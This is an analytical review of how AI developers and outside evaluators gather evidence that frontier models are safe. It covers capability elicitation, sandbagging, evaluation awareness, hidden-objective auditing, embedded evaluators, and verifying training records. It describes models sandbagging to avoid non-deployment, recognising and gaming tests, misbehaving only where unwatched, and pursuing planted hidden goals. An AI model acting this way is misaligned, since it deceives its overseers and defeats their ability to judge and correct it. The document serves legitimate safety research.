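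However, the report does not support relying on tests alone. The committee considered testing indispensable, even for a program that had been proved correct, but thought it would rarely be enough to show high levels of dependability. The rest of the evidence had to come from analysing the program, sometimes by mathematical proof, and developers were to keep critical parts simple enough to analyse. Nobody can analyse a frontier model's billions of weights in this way, so a developer with excellent test results and records would still lack a large part of the evidence the committee wanted in 2007.

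### Why abilities are easier to test than intentions

Hubinger's greater confidence in capability tests depends on how the testers go about them.

If testers only ask the model questions, a model that recognises the test can hide what it can do. Testers can make this harder with the method Hubinger had in mind, which is to fine-tune the model on worked examples of the dangerous task and then measure it on new ones. To keep appearing incapable, the model would have to arrange its own thinking so that training could not remove the pretence, which researchers call gradient hacking. This would probably require the model to know in detail how changes to its weights would affect it. Hubinger therefore expected such tests to remain trustworthy until models were well beyond human ability.

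When testers can recognise success at a task but can't produce examples of it, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts. A model can resist this more easily than training on examples, because if it never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. Deliberately avoiding good attempts in this way is called exploration hacking. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on whatever weak examples people can produce before rewarding better attempts. A model that can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate won't know when it is safe to hold back.

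These methods don't carry over to alignment. Suppose testers want to know whether a model would sabotage its user's work if it thought nobody would notice. Training it to commit sabotage shows only that it can, and training it to behave well can't expose a model that is already pretending to. Training may also change the disposition they wanted to measure. So they have to observe the model without training it further, and that is the kind of test a model can game most easily.

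Hubinger thought the model would also have a built-in advantage in this contest. The model could behave well until it saw something that no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. A model that did this would miss nearly every real opportunity to misbehave, but no test would catch it. It is less clear whether the advantage extends to ordinary situations, since a convincing set of office emails may be about as easy to fake as to check.

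In 2023 Hubinger said that good alignment tests were not yet urgent, because most models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if they were misaligned. That is harder to argue now. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents related to how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

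### How far elicitation can go

Redwood Research treats a capability test as an attempt to find an upper bound on the harm a particular model could do in a particular deployment. Testers replace the adversary they fear with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If they fear human misuse, they compare the two on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors trying to misuse the model probably outnumbers the lone terrorists it stands in for and is probably more skilled. If they fear the model itself, the stand-in is a version of the model that they have trained or prompted to do its best. They then have to argue that the deployed model could not do better.

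Redwood is less confident than Hubinger that fine-tuning gets a model to perform at its best, and worries less about gradient hacking than about more ordinary failures. People may be unable to demonstrate the strategy that works best for the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one left to its own methods. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough. If a model holds back on only a few of many tasks, its average training score hardly changes, so training may not correct the behavior. A model might also develop some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, without being trained on month-long tasks. Testers might then have no practical way to train the model to show those abilities.

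Testers also have to choose which tasks to train on and which to keep for measurement. In Redwood's example, testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly assign five to each group. If the model is hiding only its ability to collude with other models, collusion has an even chance of being among the measured tasks. Training on the other five might then do nothing to reveal it.

If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its scores there may look oddly low next to its other results. If it sandbags on many, it is working against all the engineers who are trying to make it better at them. Redwood thinks sandbagging would be hardest to get away with where people know what scores to expect. By contrast, a low score at fooling a detector attached to the model's own internals wouldn't look suspicious, because nobody knows how good a model should be at that.

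Redwood did not think the models of the time were capable of targeted sandbagging, so simple prompting would have been good enough. Results from OpenAI make this hard to assume today. In one test, its o3 model learned that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in capabilities training, and in 10.8% of samples from the released version. Training also significantly increased its reasoning about being tested, but did not produce the same increase in a control version where a low score would prevent deployment. So the model seems to have been responding to the incentive, though few real capability tests include a stated consequence like this.

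Anthropic looked for sandbagging by Opus 4.6 in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Another model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, and researchers who read the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging. They also compared successive checkpoints on about 200 tasks, because a model that started to sandbag partway through training should get worse at some of them. Scores dropped markedly on eight tasks. Anthropic could explain six of the drops, mostly by refusals or by tests on which scores were already close to the maximum. It suspected that the other two, on tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, were harmless variation, but did not fully understand them. Anthropic thinks sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily escape these checks if the model never wrote about it. A tester with only the finished model could not have made the comparison, because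 it requires earlier checkpoints.

Researchers can test their elicitation methods on models they have taught to sandbag. They train a "password-locked" model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then see whether their methods recover the hidden ability without the password. Success is encouraging, but a model that learned to sandbag by itself might do so differently. Researchers also cannot hide an ability behind a password if they have never observed it, so Redwood Research expects these experiments to be least conclusive for the most capable models.

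Even perfect elicitation would leave other assumptions to justify. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators must also have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. For misuse, it might be enough to find every route that malicious people would find. A model acting by itself might find a route nobody has thought of, and might not need the skills that the proxy tasks measure. Predicting the danger of future models requires further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify that one. They would require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and would halt development if the defence failed. They would still run the tests, but would not let anyone cite them as proof of safety without such a defence.

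One test of Opus 4.6, for example, was meant to measure whether the model could misbehave so rarely and selectively that testing before release would miss it. Anthropic found that it had clearly failed to get the model's best performance, badly enough to undermine the results, and it had no other test ready. The ability that matters most for trusting the other tests therefore went largely unmeasured.

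### Models that recognise the test

The main objection to relying on direct evaluation is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic gave Apollo Research two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in late January 2026. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo judged that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It declined to give a formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo's position corresponds to a factor of about 1 in the odds calculation in the first section.

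The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot of the same model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. It also measured how often the model mentioned being evaluated and how well it could recognise an evaluation when asked.

| Model | Mentioned being evaluated | Identified which of two conversations was the evaluation | Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation |
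|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Guessing would give 50% in the third column. The last column would be more informative alongside the share of real conversations that each model mistook for tests. Still, the newest of the three models talked about evaluation least and was best at recognising when it was being evaluated. A supervisor who had seen only how often the models talked about evaluation would have concluded that the problem was going away.

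A model might mention something less often even though it still recognises it. It may no longer need to work the matter out in words, as Apollo suspected of GPT-5.6, or training may have taught it that such remarks aren't rewarded. These cases are hard to interpret. When OpenAI tested whether o3 would falsify logs, the model reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of samples at the late capabilities stage and 2.7% in the released version, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have kept reasoning about the graders without writing it down. In March 2026 OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

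A model's awareness of being tested can grow without anyone training for it. During o3's capabilities training, which came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests that it recognised as such rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never identified a capability test as an alignment test, but its broader reasoning about rewards and oversight increased on those tests too. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, since in some tests the model reasoned about oversight more often without writing noticeably more. OpenAI's researchers also needed extensive manual review to notice that o3 had begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, which a simple search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed.

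Anthropic's 2026 system cards show no steady trend in how often models mention being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, Anthropic reported significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always state.

The company now also looks for this awareness inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from its automated behavioural tests, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic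 does little to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Awareness is a problem for the tester only if it changes the model's behaviour, so without such an estimate an outsider cannot tell how far to discount the test results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how announcing a test changes a model's behaviour. The task offered an easy way to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it. Fable 5.2 behaved better in both cases, but its behaviour under an announced test was a much worse guide to what it did otherwise. The result is tentative and comes from a single task with a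 blunt announcement. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as its nearest rival, yet it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap.

### Ways around the problem

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations during training, and suppressing evaluation awareness inside the model. Testers have tried the third in some detail.

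Anthropic has run experiments on several models to suppress their internal representations of being tested. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose internal signs of recognising alignment tests had increased dramatically during training. For Opus 4.6, researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing a conversation with a user. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model worked, they pushed its activity away from that direction about as hard as they could without garbling its output. As a control, they did the same with directions from pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

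Suppressing one of the four test-related directions had a clear effect. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more in the automated behavioural tests, mainly by going along with harmful instructions from users or operators. It then misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ordinarily do, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. So the usual tests may make the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing the suspicion would also weaken a defence that works in real use.

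In scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misbehaviour stayed near zero whatever the researchers suppressed. For the blackmail scenario, Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for unwritten awareness of being tested. Suppression had almost eliminated the model's written remarks about being tested, but unwritten awareness fell only from very common to fairly common, so the experiment does not show what the model would do if it really believed in the situation. On two sets of biology questions, suppression made no significant difference to the scores, which is some evidence against sandbagging there.

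Access to internals can also help testers interpret behaviour they have already seen. Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output, for instance saying that the tool had returned 491 when it had returned 492. This looked like deception, but tracing the computation showed an innocent cause. The model had worked out the correct answer, 491, before using the tool, and this earlier answer overrode the tool's. However, its internal activity just afterwards suggested that it recognised its report as misleading. Testers could hardly have distinguished the cause of the error from this later awareness by observing behaviour alone.

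Realistic tests have a mixed record. Opus 4.6 could tell the UK government institute's carefully built simulations from real use in four out of five pairs. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, murder and financial crime. The model so often said it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). More realism should help, and developers can use models to write more convincing tests. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to build software to disguise test prompts, the model refused, partly on the grounds that this would undermine safety evaluations.

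Testers can avoid invented scenarios by reusing real requests. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to its coding assistant, and flagged no sabotage. By the 3/n rule, this puts the rate of detectable sabotage below about one in 3,000 such requests, at 95% confidence. However, ordinary coding requests may rarely offer anything worth sabotaging. Opus 4.6 also committed no sabotage in a contrived scenario that gave the model a motive, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 committed sabotage 0.8% of the time. Anthropic cautions that awareness of the test could have affected that result.

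The remaining option is to monitor the model in actual use, where the situation is real. OpenAI searched samples of its traffic for reasoning about graders and oversight, and confirmed the matches by hand. It found such reasoning in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, far below the rates in its alignment tests. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote out. A company also can't collect such figures until people have started to depend on the model, although it can begin with its own staff.

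Monitoring real use can also miss misbehavior. OpenAI worries that a model might behave well only where it believes someone is watching. If a customer's privacy terms prevent the company from keeping logs, the model could reasonably infer that nobody will review its work. The company would then have the least data on the conversations where such a model would be most likely to misbehave.

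## The case for requiring both, and how it is being tried

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to rely on one kind of evidence alone. Hubinger wanted to keep behavioural tests, and the National Research Council committee wanted auditable records. The third position would require both kinds of evidence. Before releasing a model or continuing to train it, a company should present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument will include claims about both the training and the finished model, and it fails if any claim it depends on lacks support.

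There are two reasons to ask for both kinds of evidence. Sometimes only one kind is relevant to a claim the safety case needs. For example, chip logs show how much compute a company used. When both kinds are relevant to the same claim, a dangerous model has to get past two checks instead of one.

### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research has worked the position out for one danger, a model that tries to subvert the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence if they are to continue safely:

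1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion if any occurred.

Only the claim about incentives is purely about process, and a reviewer would check it by examining the graders, the training data and the logged attempts. The claim about evaluations rests on direct evaluation. The claim about internal use also concerns the model's behaviour, but outsiders have to check it through the company's logs, so they need some assurance that the logs cover every use. Checking the claim about detection takes both kinds of evidence. It requires trying to get subversive reasoning past the monitors and finding out whether graders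 could read the chain of thought during training, as they could at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The claims also depend on one another. If a model could reason about subversion without anyone noticing, clean test results and clean logs would both be much weaker evidence. Evidence that training rewarded subversion would cast doubt on good test results. The absence of such evidence is less informative, because a model can retain bad behaviour from pretraining.

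Reading a random sample of the records could not establish two of the claims. The claim containing "never" covers every task that staff gave the model, and the claim about incentives covers every task in training.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole assessments around statements like these, which the developer makes and the evaluators try to verify or falsify. That makes it harder for a company to present whatever the evaluators happened to look at as evidence of overall safety. But evaluators may not examine a danger that nobody thought to write a statement about.

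### When a second check helps

Suppose that testing misses one dangerous model in five, and that a review of the training records also misses one in five. If the failures are independent, the two together miss 1/5 × 1/5, or one in 25. If the same cause makes both miss the same models, they still miss one in five together, and the second check adds expense without catching any more dangerous models.

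The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let c be the share of dangerous models that a common cause hides from both checks. For the remaining models, let each check fail independently with probability q. Then:

share missed by one check = c + (1 − c)q

share missed by both checks = c + (1 − c)q²

Keeping each check's own miss rate at 20% gives these results:

| Dangerous models hidden from both checks by a common cause | Missed by either check alone | Missed by both |
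|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

A common cause that affects only one dangerous model in 20 therefore nearly doubles the number that get through. Adding more checks with the same weakness soon helps very little. In the 5% row, a third check would reduce the share missed from 7.4% to 5.4%, and further checks could never bring it below 5%. A supervisor would do better to address the common cause than to keep adding checks.

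Two checks can also catch more together than they would if their misses were independent. In an invented example, half of all dangerous models have a secret password that their developer trained into them, and the other half picked up a bad habit in pretraining. Tests miss 40% of the models with passwords and none of the others. Reviews of post-training records miss 40% of the models with bad habits and none of those with passwords. Each check misses 20% overall, but together they catch every dangerous model. Real figures would be much less tidy, but supporters of the third position hope that each kind of evidence is similarly strong where the other is weak.

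Requiring both checks causes more false alarms than requiring one. If each check independently flags 5% of safe models by mistake, and the supervisor acts on any warning, almost 10% of safe models face a delay or further investigation.

Several things could defeat both checks. The most obvious is a dishonest developer, which keeps the training records and chooses which checkpoint the testers receive. A sufficiently capable deceptive model might recognise the tests and also produce innocent-looking training data. Evaluators who have never thought of a particular failure will neither search the records for it nor write a test for it. Similarly, if the same AI model scans the training data and grades the test transcripts, its mistakes will affect both checks.

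### Opening up a training run

Apollo's proposal for training-run assessments would give outsiders access to post-training in three tiers.

| Tier | What the developer hands over | What this risks revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Answers and raw chains of thought from intermediate checkpoints | Reasoning that a rival could use, in bulk, to train a copy of the model |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning datasets, training environments and reward models, then logged attempts with their settings | Valuable data, and details of the training algorithm needed to interpret it |
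| Process reviews | A log of interventions during training and what prompted each one | Generally less than a data inspection, since the developer can redact the log |

Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that can be stated in a sentence. A company can protect a large dataset by having evaluators work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves those computers. An evaluator who learns an algorithmic trick can't unlearn it, so companies usually rely on a confidentiality agreement instead. For this reason, data inspections are the hardest to arrange.

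Checkpoint evaluations are the easiest, and Apollo thinks companies should try a basic version immediately. The evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the company runs them on its checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly would be better, because it could then follow up on anything odd. Either way, the evaluator looks for signs of scheming that fade before the end of training. Because these are direct evaluations of unfinished models, the tier that companies can most easily grant contains the least process evidence.

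Inspecting the training data could show why a behaviour arose. The cause may be one faulty dataset, or hundreds of training environments that each encouraged the behaviour slightly, which would be much harder to fix. Apollo worries that a company's own staff will be under pressure to settle on the explanation with an easy fix. To limit what companies reveal, it suggests starting with an old training run, or with just the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The evaluator could also send instructions for an AI grader and receive only the scores, but Apollo expects that nobody could write good instructions without seeing some raw data.

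A process review examines the company's repairs. Each repair may be reasonable, but a long series of them can amount to training the model to look good. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable.

Apollo is optimistic that the assessments will cause little delay, because evaluators can work while training continues, whereas tests on the final checkpoint hold up the release. It is less hopeful that companies will find outside reviews useful, because companies are already better at finding the faults they most want to fix. Evaluators also can't develop reliable methods without access, and companies have little reason to grant access until those methods exist. Apollo concedes that even with perfect access, it isn't clear how to test properly for the emergence of scheming, since nobody has yet seen it happen outside controlled settings. Apollo also plans to conduct these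 assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies accepting the proposal.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence an outsider can place in their conclusions. At the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At the next level, they see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. The upper two levels are meant to rule out, with increasing confidence, deception by the company. The highest calls for continuous verification strong enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier companies and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

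The levels are meant to address the common cause in the arithmetic above. Auditors at any level can look at both models and records, but at the lower levels a dishonest company could mislead them about both. Apollo's tiers add new kinds of evidence but do little to solve this problem, because a company could hand over a dataset that looks complete but isn't the one it used.

### A model with a planted objective

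The best experiment on what deeper access adds is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams of researchers to investigate what was wrong with it. The teams knew neither the goal nor how the model had acquired it.

The goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to reveal the goal. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits.

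The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

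This result is encouraging for the third position, but it is weaker than "three out of three against none out of one" suggests. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could have been due to its members or to bad luck. The other teams received both the model's weights, which improve direct evaluation, and its training data, which provides process evidence, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. A real training run might produce the same goal without any document describing it. The researchers also gave the teams genuine data, so the game did not test what happens when a company falsifies its records.

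In a follow-up study, researchers who knew the answer tried eight auditing techniques. They found that the model would reveal information it normally concealed when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. A team without the training data might have succeeded with this technique.

Later studies have mostly replaced the human teams with AI investigators. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a wider test, *AuditBench* (2026), from 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their investigator sometimes benefited from tools for inspecting a model's internals, but it did best with tools that only prompted the model. They also found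 that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. The model in the original game had learned about reward models from synthetic documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.

Deeper access can help direct evaluation even without evidence about how a model was developed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. When they removed thoughts about being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary access could not have run this experiment, but it required no training records. More access and more process evidence are therefore separate demands, although evaluators usually make them together.

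### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The promises followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since a test cannot prevent something that has already happened. But the argument is more about when to look than about which kind of evidence to use. Tests on an earlier checkpoint, or better monitoring of it, might have given some warning. A stronger reason to look inside the company is Apollo's further point that many risks depend on the controls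 around a model. Testing the model does not show whether the company monitors every internal use or how staff respond to an alarming result.

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce an arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says it has started giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can instead examine the information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six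 évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

METR had already shown that an outside reader can find fault with a company's reasoning without running a new test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from automating AI research and judged that the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

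In November, METR published its first assessment under the closer arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is accelerating AI research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of what it shows. Even with access, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

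The report's account of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development still raised concern in the field and prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors, which included time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

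| Organisation | Subject of the assessment | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could subvert their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the quality of its monitors | Checkpoints, logged attempts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
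| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying model internals | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own tools |

Nominally, this puts the third position into practice. Apollo's assessment uses its four claims, and METR can compare what happened in training with what OpenAI's monitors reported. Goodfire's work is less like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

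OpenAI keeps considerable control over the assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models whose risks arise before release. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

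The terms also give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions or a refused attestation weakened its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. It accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. These rules make it harder for OpenAI to conceal that it has withheld information, but they don't give the public access to that information.

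Critics say the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing, which directly addresses the shared blind spots described above. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

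OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims.

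Apollo's own verdict is less favourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months, and described the right to explain the work's limits publicly as essential. By December Apollo was publicly explaining those limits, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers them too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training."

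Even with such a narrow scope, Apollo would refute the claim that training gave no incentive for subversion if it found that this part of the training rewarded it. If Apollo finds nothing, the claim remains almost untested for the rest of the run. The 3/n rule doesn't help here because it assumes a random sample, and Apollo sees only the part that the company agreed to open.

Apollo Research's two reports from the pilot are still to come, but its earlier work with OpenAI suggests what access to a training run can contribute. Apollo says their joint studies showed that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leadership said it wanted. A test of only the final model could have detected this preference but not its growth. In July, Apollo also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with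 checkpoints from before its release. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Because this finding is relative, it would offer little reassurance if the earlier models were also good at hiding scheming.

### What the law asks for

Neither of the main laws in this area requires anything as intrusive as a data inspection by outsiders. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the stricter of the two on direct evaluation. According to Apollo Research, the code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of several serious risks, including loss of control. Testers should elicit a model's capabilities in ways that minimise the chance that it deceives them, and developers should leave a safety margin for what their assessments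 may have missed. In-house evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its chain of thought and, where appropriate, its internal activity. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access.

The code generally expects independent outsiders to evaluate a model as well, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. For process evidence, the code asks signatories to document how they trained the model, where the data came from and what compute they used. This documentation consists mostly of the company's own descriptions, which regulators can request.

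California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more heavily on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require any outside involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases outside deliberate testing for such behaviour in which a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invents its process evidence could face a penalty if the deception is discovered.

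## Whether a record of training can be proved true

A penalty for false statements deters a company only if someone can detect them, and false claims about training are currently hard to detect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared EU, US and UK approaches and found that all three relied on companies' own figures for compute. None had an independent way to check that the figures were accurate or that a company had disclosed every relevant training run.

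A company can sign a list of its datasets, code and settings and bind the list to the exact model file, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes. This prevents anyone from altering the list or swapping the file later, but the list could have been false from the start. An outsider still needs a way to confirm that the claimed training run produced the model.

### Repeating parts of the run

A government could check a training record by repeating the whole run and comparing the results, but it would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Even if the record is accurate, the repeated run will end with slightly different weights because of small variations in how chips calculate.

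In a 2021 method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training and logs the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs only a few stretches of the run. The method was meant to settle who had trained a model, so it only had to make forging a log take more computation than honest training. But according to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers constructed logs that passed the check and took less computation than training.

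Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. A developer should be unable to pass off a false dataset even if it is willing to spend more than the original run cost. The verifier receives a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints. The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer fixes the dataset before training and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
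2. The hash, combined with a small number that the developer may choose, becomes the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data.
3. The developer trains the model, saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data, and gives the verifier the transcript.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and tests, for every segment, whether the next checkpoint remembers the data that the developer claims to have used.
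5. The verifier re-runs any suspicious segments, along with a few random ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

Tying the seed to the data blocks the easiest forgeries. Otherwise a developer could present nearly finished weights as the starting point, or design fake examples that push the weights to whatever values it wants. Designing such examples requires knowing what the weights will be when the model trains on them. But editing an example changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the order of all the data, so the developer would have to start again. The developer also loses most of its freedom to choose random numbers, a freedom that Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable white-box backdoors depended on.

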